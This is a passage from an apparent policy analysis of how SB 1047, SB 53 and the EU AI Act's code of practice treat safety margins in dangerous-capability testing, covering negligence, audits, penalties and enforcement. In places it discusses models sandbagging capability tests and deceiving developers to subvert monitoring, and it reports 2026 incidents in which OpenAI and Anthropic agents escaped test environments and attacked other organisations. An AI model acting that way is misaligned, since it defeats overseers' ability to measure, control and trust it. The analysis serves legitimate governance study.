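Here B is the cost of the precaution, ΔP is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Courts also consider other factors and rarely multiply actual numbers, but the formula shows what the parties would argue about.

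A hypothetical precaution costs $2 million and guards against a harm of $500 million, the lowest figure that counted as critical. If it cuts the probability of the harm by 1 percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of $5 million, so reasonable care requires it. If it cuts the probability by only 0.1 percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of $0.5 million, and the developer may skip it. The break-even point is a cut of 0.4 percentage points.

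A safety margin is an unusual precaution because it often costs nothing. In the first section's example, with a threshold of 40%, a 15-point margin changed the verdict for a model that scored 30% but not for one that scored 20%. When the verdict does change, the developer has to pay for whatever follows, such as stronger monitoring or a later launch. Suppose that costs the $2 million. What it buys depends on at least three quantities, and the figures here are again invented:

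- There is a 10% chance that the model's real ability is above the threshold.
- If it is, there is a 10% chance that someone uses the model to cause the $500 million harm.
- The extra safeguards would stop half of those attacks.

Multiplying the three gives a reduction of 0.5%, or 1 in 200, which is worth $2.5 million, so the margin is required. If the chance in the second line is 5% rather than 10%, the saving falls to $1.25 million and the margin is no longer required.

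Nobody could tell a court with any confidence whether that chance is 5% or 10%. It depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, what other skills and materials they have, and how often they would fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, but attacks on the scale of a critical harm are rare or have never happened, so there is little data to use.

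The chance in the first line is also hard to estimate. A developer can calculate the part that comes from sampling noise. If a model scores 30% on 50 tasks, noise alone leaves a chance of about 6% to 8%, depending on the statistical method, that its true rate is 40% or more. But that calculation assumes the test was otherwise sound. To add the chance of under-elicitation or sandbagging, the developer has to estimate how much its own test missed. That estimate is partly circular, because the test is also the developer's main evidence about the model's ability.

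Sometimes the loss is large enough to settle the question anyway. If L is $50 billion rather than $500 million, the $2 million precaution is required once it cuts the probability by 1 in 25,000. A pandemic could easily cost more than $50 billion. The formula therefore supports a margin for biological weapons even on quite sceptical assumptions about attackers, but for a cyberattack near the $500 million minimum the answer could go either way.

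Reasonable care probably required some allowance for test error when a model scored close to a level that could lead to mass deaths. It did not require a margin as such, because a developer could have spent the same money on better tests or on safeguards for every model regardless of score. Developers also could not have known in advance how much was enough. The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to issue guidance on developers' duties by 1 January 2027. That guidance might have recommended a margin, but developers would only have had to consider it.

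Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" to get around the problem of proving what a careful developer would have done. Someone harmed by an AI model could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model had behaved much like a human wrongdoer. This would help when a model itself commits something like a crime, but less when it correctly answers a question and a person uses the answer to build a weapon, one of the main dangers that capability tests try to measure.

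### Audits and penalties

From 1 January 2026, the final bill would have required each developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would have had to report any failures to comply and assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report. The June version set a later start date, 2028, but made an auditor's certificate a condition of release. The final bill dropped that condition.

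An audit of this kind is more likely to catch a developer that skips its own tests than one that runs them all and draws too confident a conclusion. The auditor could have criticised a protocol with no margin as careless, but could not have cited a rule requiring one. The Government Operations Agency was to issue binding rules for auditors by January 2027, a year after the audits were due to start.

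The Attorney General could sue over violations of the bill, but the August amendments allowed penalties only for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum penalties were the same as in the 5 June text. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications.

Suppose a developer spent $100 million on training compute, tested carelessly and released a model that someone then used to cause $500 million of damage. The civil penalty for a first violation could not exceed 10% of the compute cost, or $10 million. The developer could owe more than that, because the Attorney General could also recover monetary and punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. If the same careless testing had led to no harm, the developer would have faced no civil penalty unless there was an imminent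 threat.

That left injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) as the main remedy before any harm. The bill allowed the Attorney General to seek one for any violation. Calvin's overview points out that existing California law reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, but he thought the state could meet that test when it really needed to. To stop a release because a developer's margin was too thin, the state would have had to persuade a judge that the model might well be dangerous despite a passing score. The state would have been as uncertain about the probabilities as the developer, and it would have had less access to the model.

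The bill would still have given outsiders more information. It required developers to publish redacted protocols, give the Attorney General the full versions on request and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also protected employees who told the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk, even if their employer had broken no law. An engineer who thought a dangerous model had narrowly passed its tests, and that the result was misleading, could have reported it.

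SB 1047's list of reportable incidents covered events such as theft, the failure of controls and autonomous behaviour, but not the discovery of a new way to bring out a model's abilities. A developer that learned of such a technique might have waited until its next annual review to deal with it, although the ban on making a model available at unreasonable risk arguably applied all year.

### The veto

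The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the final text the next day by 30 to 9. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It applied only to the largest and most expensive ones, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any regulation should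 rest on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

He did not mention test error, reasonable care or the removal of the safety margin. He agreed that safety protocols were necessary and that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He also accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

The objection about size is partly right, since training compute is only a rough guide to danger. But it supports covering more models, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the bill was too strict. The point about high-risk settings is weaker, because a chatbot that helps someone grow a pathogen is dangerous even on an ordinary laptop. It makes more sense for software that screens job applicants or controls a power station.

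Newsom's preference for judging a system's "actual risks" regardless of its size would also have made the quality of capability tests more important. A developer can count the operations in a training run without testing the model. But if tests decided which models the law covered, a test that understated a model's abilities could exempt a dangerous model from the law, so the case for a margin would have been stronger than under SB 1047.

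In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the governor's criticisms contradictory and rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He also said that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". That was accurate about rules written for frontier models, but too sweeping if it included general negligence law, which still applied.

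SB 1047 never took effect. Newsom turned instead to a group of experts that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and the group's report on frontier AI policy preceded SB 53.

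## SB 53: publishing a framework and following it

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to study AI governance and recommend best practices, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). One problem the group faced was the "evidence dilemma", as the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 calls it. Lawmakers may act too late if they wait for solid evidence of a danger, but they may write the wrong rules if they act early.

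The group drew on empirical research, historical case studies and modelling. Anthropic, an AI developer that supported SB 53, described the group's approach as "trust but verify", according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Under this approach, companies would disclose how they handle risk, and the state would not prescribe technical methods. The law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), are similar. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public, so it made reporting mandatory. The findings also state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law creates no duty of care.

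Applied to safety margins, the argument is that nobody yet knows how large a margin should be. If the state makes the leading companies publish how they set their thresholds, it can learn from their practice and legislate later without fixing a bad number in law now. This is a reasonable answer to a problem SB 1047's drafters never solved. But a published framework mainly shows what a company intends. A margin proves too small when someone gets more capability out of the model than the company's testers did, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check for that.

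The "verify" half also became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects the official digests of successive versions, includes one that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Lawmakers dropped this requirement. The bill had also required a protocol describing the developer's testing procedures "in specific detail". Amendments dated 5 September 2025 in the California Legislature's floor analysis replaced this with a "frontier AI framework", which has to describe only how the developer "approaches" a list of topics.

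### Who has to do what

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anyone who has trained one, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties that matter for safety margins apply only to large frontier developers.

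| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
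| Make no such statements about compliance with the framework | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties under the Act | No | Yes |

The Act bars smaller frontier developers (last row) from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but sets no penalty if they do. Revenue is also a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models might be. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model as capable as its rivals' and have no duty to write a framework until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

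The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which is narrower than SB 1047's critical harm. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
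- carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item doesn't cover a cyberattack that a human directs closely, using the model as a tool. A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 without setting a threshold for how much its model helps human hackers, although SB 1047 would have covered that help.

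### What the framework must describe

The Act lists ten topics for the framework. Section 22757.12(a)(2) is the natural place for a margin, because it covers how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The thresholds "may include" several tiers, which can work as a margin if the developer attaches precautions to a tier below the danger it is worried about. But a single threshold with no margin also satisfies this item.

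Two further items require the framework to describe how the developer applies mitigations based on its assessments, and how it reviews both the assessments and the mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Covering internal use matters because a company may use a model in its own research for months before customers see it. A separate item covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

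The developer must also describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations. An outside evaluator might find an ability that the developer's own testers missed, but the Act doesn't set how much access or time the evaluator gets. It also doesn't clearly require an outside assessment. A developer could say that it uses outside evaluators only when it thinks they are needed.

Finally, the framework must explain how the developer revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. A developer worried about later gains in capability could promise to retest its models whenever a new prompting technique appears. The Act itself requires only a yearly review of the framework, which a company can carry out without running any new tests.

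SB 53 does not require a safety margin or set a standard for eliciting a model's capabilities. A developer can comply whether it gives the model one attempt per task or a hundred, with or without tools. The Act also has no rule that stops a deployment, whereas SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a developer could write a framework that calls for a meeting of senior staff when a model crosses a threshold, and could release the model after that meeting.

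The Act uses the word "elicit" in its definition of a critical safety incident. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The definition could make some sandbagging reportable. If a model deliberately fails a biology test, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to elicit knowledge of biology rather than deception. The developer could still argue that a capability test is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. If that argument fails, the developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering the deception.

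### How a margin becomes binding

The Act makes a large developer comply with its own framework, so a voluntary margin can become a legal duty. In the invented test from the first section, the threshold is 40% and the margin is 15 points. Suppose the developer writes both numbers into its framework and promises extra safeguards for any model that isn't safely below the threshold. A new model scores 30%, or 45% with the margin added, so the developer must apply the safeguards. If it releases the model without them, it has failed to comply with its framework, even if the model harms nobody.

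If the developer then publishes a report claiming that it followed the framework, it commits a separate violation if that claim is materially false or misleading. The Act makes an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincere belief is not enough if the company failed to make obvious checks.

The exception covers statements, not failures to follow the framework. If a software bug recorded the model's score as 20% even though the developer had checked its software carefully, the exception would probably cover the developer's statement that the model passed. But if the model's true score was within 15 points of the threshold, and the developer had promised in its framework to apply safeguards to such models, it would still have broken that promise. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could treat an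 honest mistake leniently.

A promised margin can also do little to constrain the developer if the framework leaves the rest of the testing method open. Suppose a model scores 30% with five attempts at each task and 20% with one. If the framework doesn't fix the number of attempts, the developer can use the lower score, add 15 points and clear the model at 35%. A small margin on a demanding test might catch more than a large margin on an easy one.

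The developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new version and justify the change. Say the developer cuts its margin from 15 points to 5 on 1 March and the next day releases the model that scored 30%. With the smaller margin the total is 35%, so the model passes, and the public may not learn of the change until 31 March. The state could argue that an unpublished framework doesn't count, because the Act requires the developer to publish the one that applies to its models. The text doesn't settle the point, but the 30-day period would have little purpose if a change took effect only on publication.

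Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that members of the public can't sue a company for breaking the Act. Whistleblowers, however, can sue over retaliation. The penalty section doesn't mention injunctions. The Act leaves duties under other laws in place, so someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence and might cite the company's failure to keep to its safety margin as evidence of carelessness.

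The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. In the previous section's example, the extra safeguards that a margin triggered cost $2 million. If skipping them counts as one violation, the company saves money even when the state catches it and wins the maximum penalty. But the Act doesn't explain how to count violations, and a court that counted every model or every week on sale separately could impose a much larger total.

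### What the developer has to disclose

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new model. For every frontier developer, the report covers:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and types of output;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

None of this would help a reader judge a safety margin. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to meet its framework. It can include these summaries in a system card, the technical document AI companies already tend to publish with a new model.

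An outsider checking a margin would need at least the score, the threshold and the margin, and preferably the prompts, tools and number of attempts. The Act requires "summaries", which may leave most of that out. A reader told only that the model stayed below its biological threshold can't know whether it scored 5% or 39%.

Developers may also redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. A company could plausibly argue that publishing an exact threshold for biological weapons would help a rival or a terrorist. It would have to describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, to the extent those same concerns allowed, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The redacted margin would still bind the company, but only insiders and perhaps the state would know if the company violated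 it.

A large developer must send summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to disasters. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing. The Act doesn't list what a summary must contain, so the score and the margin are optional here too. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents, but that report doesn't cover the summaries.

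### Training that continues after the first run

SB 53 deals with post-training modifications partly through its definition of a frontier model. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification that the developer applies. If a company used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's first run and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the model would qualify because the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold, although neither stage does alone.

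This prevents a developer from staying below the threshold by moving part of the training to a later stage. But a small firm that spends $10,000 fine-tuning another company's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer itself, because the definition refers to computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use".

The count covers training and leaves out several other ways of making a model more capable. The harness changes described in the first section nearly tripled a model's ARC-AGI-3 score but added nothing to its training compute. A web browser, a better prompt or more computation for each answer would add nothing to it either.

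The rule on modified models could apply to some of these changes. A developer that deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model must publish a new transparency report, and a large developer must again summarise its risk assessments. But the Act doesn't define "substantially modified". The framework has to describe how the developer decides what counts, so one company might include a new set of tools while another includes only new training.

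The Act covers improvements by customers less clearly. If a customer discovers a prompt that doubles a model's score on a dangerous task, the developer hasn't deployed anything new and owes no new report. SB 1047 required a developer's protocol to describe how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, but SB 53 doesn't. A developer could still have to consider foreseeable changes by customers, since catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risks from a model's deployment. Beyond that, the developer decides how much room to leave for later gains.

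### The incentive to write vaguely

A company that must keep its written promises has a reason to promise little. Suppose one large developer writes the 15-point margin into its framework, and a competitor writes that it will "take uncertainty into account as appropriate". Each tests a model, gets a score of 30% against a threshold of 40%, and releases it without extra safeguards. The first developer has clearly broken its framework, so its more careful drafting exposes it to an obvious penalty. The second faces no obvious penalty because it can say that it considered the uncertainty and found the result acceptable.

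This objection is largely right about the text, but the size of the incentive is less clear because the penalty is so small. A company that can easily afford $1 million has little financial reason either to avoid a precise promise or to keep one. Lawyers may be more concerned about lawsuits under other laws, where the other side could use a broken written promise against the company.

The Act puts some limit on how vague a framework can be. It penalises a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a document that only promises responsible testing arguably doesn't *describe* how the company defines its thresholds. The Attorney General could challenge a framework made up only of such promises. That argument wouldn't help much with safety margins, since a framework can describe the company's thresholds in detail without mentioning a margin.

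Future standards could narrow the choice further if they are specific enough. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body recommended a method for setting margins, a company that ignored the recommendation would have trouble writing this part of its framework honestly. But the company only has to describe its approach to incorporating standards, so it could probably comply by explaining why it had adopted only part of a standard.

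Whistleblowers offer a more immediate check. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the Act to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground doesn't depend on the framework's wording, so an engineer who has reasonable cause to believe that a dangerous model passed a weak test can report it even if the company never promised a stronger test.

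Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask for an injunction. These protections make it harder for a company to hide a bad test result. But the Attorney General can penalise only violations, and even if a whistleblower proves that a vague framework led to a weak test, that may not be a violation.

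Publication gives companies a different reason to be specific, since customers, journalists and rival developers can compare two frameworks and ask why only one states a margin. This probably has some effect on companies that sell to banks, hospitals or governments, because those customers have to justify their choice of supplier. The pressure is weak if companies redact the numbers or use tests that can't be compared, and no company looks worse than its rivals if every framework is equally vague.

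The Attorney General could challenge a company under SB 53 for claiming to leave "a generous margin" while leaving none, even if its framework contains no number. A company that wants to avoid liability is safest saying nothing about margins, which the Act permits.

Together, these checks make it harder for a company to lie about its testing than to promise little. A company benefits from committing to a precise margin only if buyers or the public care about it, so the objection still holds against SB 53 as a way of getting companies to adopt margins. The objection is weaker against the working group's approach, which included verification, because an auditor with access to the tests could have reported that a company's method was weak even if the company had kept every written promise.

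### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's most prominent action against an AI developer in 2026 relied on laws older than SB 53. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

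The California Attorney General's Office cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53, in the caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. The second allegation resembles the kind of failure SB 53 penalises, if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

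California probably sued under the older laws because they offer more remedies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants injunctions and the surrender of profits, as well as $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, as much as 400 violations at that rate, but its penalty section provides no way to make a company change its testing. The unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so a future case could perhaps seek these broader remedies for a breach of SB 53.

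If the state wins on its claim of misleading statements, general assurances about safety will also carry legal risk, and companies will have less incentive to write vaguely than they do under SB 53 alone. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company also said it had worked openly to understand and address the incidents. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported them.

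The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If the state's account is accurate, even an Attorney General with a subpoena struggled to learn what happened in a company's tests, and an outsider who has only a summary in a transparency report would find it much harder to verify them.

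Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, predicted in February that outside audits might return to California law under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The 2025 versions of two other California bills also dealt with outside checks. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Either could have made checks more credible, but neither version set a safety margin for the checkers to apply.

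SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Those recommendations could change which companies the Act covers, but adding a duty to leave a safety margin would require new legislation.

The federal government has opposed state AI laws in general. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a task force to challenge them. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the Justice Department set it up the next month and planned to argue that some state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations. The department then joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s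 ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026), but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which reviewed the federal campaign in late November, mentions no suit against SB 53.

Congress could override SB 53 by statute, and SB 53 itself yields to federal law where the two conflict. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A state rule requiring a margin might fall outside all three subjects, since it would govern how a company acts on a test result. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a revision that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade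 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text was not yet public at the end of the month.

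## The EU code's required safety margin and its legal force

Of the three texts, only the EU code requires a safety margin, in its Safety and Security chapter. However, the requirement applies only to developers that have signed the chapter. The European Commission can fine a developer for infringing the AI Act, but not for infringing the code itself.

Article 55 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, whether or not the provider has signed the code. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) gave the working definition of models with systemic risk as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under Article 55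 but not SB 53.

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises the four duties in Article 55. A provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks;
- monitor, report and address serious incidents;
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

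None of these mentions a safety margin, which comes only from the code. Under Article 55(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities initially assume it complies. Article 55(2) gives no such presumption for following the code, and the code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

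A signatory could therefore follow the code and still infringe the Act, for instance by leaving a sensible margin but failing to deal with a risk that its own staff had reported. A signatory that left no margin would break its commitment under the code but would not necessarily infringe the Act, because the Commission would still have to find that it had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. The signatory could try to show that it had assessed and mitigated the risk in another way, though this would be awkward to argue after choosing the code as its way of showing compliance.

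### Who signed

The European Commission listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Probably not all signatories have to set a margin. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the safety chapter is optional for a provider that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk, and several of the 21 are small or specialised firms.

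Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the code. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

A provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 55 does not require those means to include a margin. A non-signatory could argue, for example, that it gives every model its strongest safeguards whatever the test score, so an underestimate would not affect them. It would still have to explain how it deals with test error, because a provider that relies on unreliable tests has not properly assessed the risk.

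The code may also influence how the Commission judges companies that never signed it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is his interpretation, not official guidance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard that could shape expectations beyond the EU. If the AI Office uses the chapter as a benchmark, a non-signatory without a safety margin will need an alternative that is at least as good.

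The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* notes that companies that decline to sign the code lose the legal certainty a signatory gets, and Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Less scrutiny is a strange incentive in the case of the safety margin, because the developer sets its own margin and someone else needs to check it.

### What the Commission can do

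The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Four articles now let the Commission challenge a safety margin.

| Article | Power | Possible use against a doubtful margin |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Obtain the score, the tier, the margin and the reasons for them |
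| 92 | Evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code | Repeat the developer's tests with better tools or more attempts |
| 93 | Request mitigations, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Keep a model off the market until it has stronger safeguards |
| 101 | Impose fines | Penalise a developer that negligently failed to assess a risk |

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the Board, which represents the EU's member states. The Office can do this to check compliance if the documents it obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before asking for access, the AI Office may question the provider about its internal tests in a "structured dialogue".

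The European Commission's power to demand changes is less straightforward. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties for ordinary general-purpose models, but not with Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk. For systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigations if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". On this wording, it has to test the model before it can demand extra safeguards, even if the developer's explanation of its margin looks thin.

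The third power in Article 93, to have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, has no such condition, so the most drastic measure has the fewest written prerequisites. In practice the difference is probably small, because any measure must be "necessary and appropriate", and the Commission would struggle to defend a recall without test evidence.

A provider can avoid a formal request by offering commitments during the structured dialogue, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. A margin of a specific size could become enforceable this way. For instance, a provider might offer to apply its strongest biological safeguards to any model that scores above 25%. If the Commission made that commitment binding, the provider could no longer change the threshold on its own.

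ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. At €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Fines on this scale make it much less likely than under SB 53 that a developer would save money by skipping safeguards.

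To fine a provider, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. An honest mistake about a margin can lead to a fine only if a careful company would have avoided it. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A company that told the Commission it had left a margin of 15 points when it had left 5 would risk a fine even if its model was harmless.

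### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The other covered safety, including independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

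On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations.

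Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, announced in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent both companies further questions about these incidents on the previous Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists what the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU;
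- how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices;
- whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor, as some reports had suggested.

None of these questions is directly about safety margins, but a company answering the second honestly might say that it had underestimated its models and now uses a larger margin.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission, which had not fined anyone, confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

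A formal case would raise the question of whether the Act, which exempts some research activities, covers incidents during internal testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code would support that approach, because its signatories agree to assess systemic risk during development as well as at release.

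### Setting the tiers

Independent experts wrote the code over several rounds of consultation. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) refined the second draft's commitments and measures, kept its objectives, and became the basis for the final round. Signatories follow the final text of July 2025, which includes the margin in Measure 4.1.

Under the code, a developer usually measures its margin from a systemic risk tier, a level that it defines and uses to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Tiers are compulsory for four risks:

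- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For any other systemic risk, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The developer must define its tiers in terms of capabilities, but it may add other factors, such as how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the resulting harm. It cannot define a tier only by the number of past incidents, for example, as that would leave a dangerous new model in the lowest tier until it caused harm.

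The tiers must also be measurable. "The model solves 40% of these laboratory planning tasks" meets this requirement, but "the model is dangerous in biology" does not. A tier need not be a percentage, and "the model can complete this attack without human help" might qualify if the developer specifies the attack and the conditions.

At least one tier must be higher than the one the model has reached. Without this rule, a developer could end its scale just below its current model and have no way to recognise the next increase in danger. Whenever a model reaches the top tier, the developer has to define a higher one.

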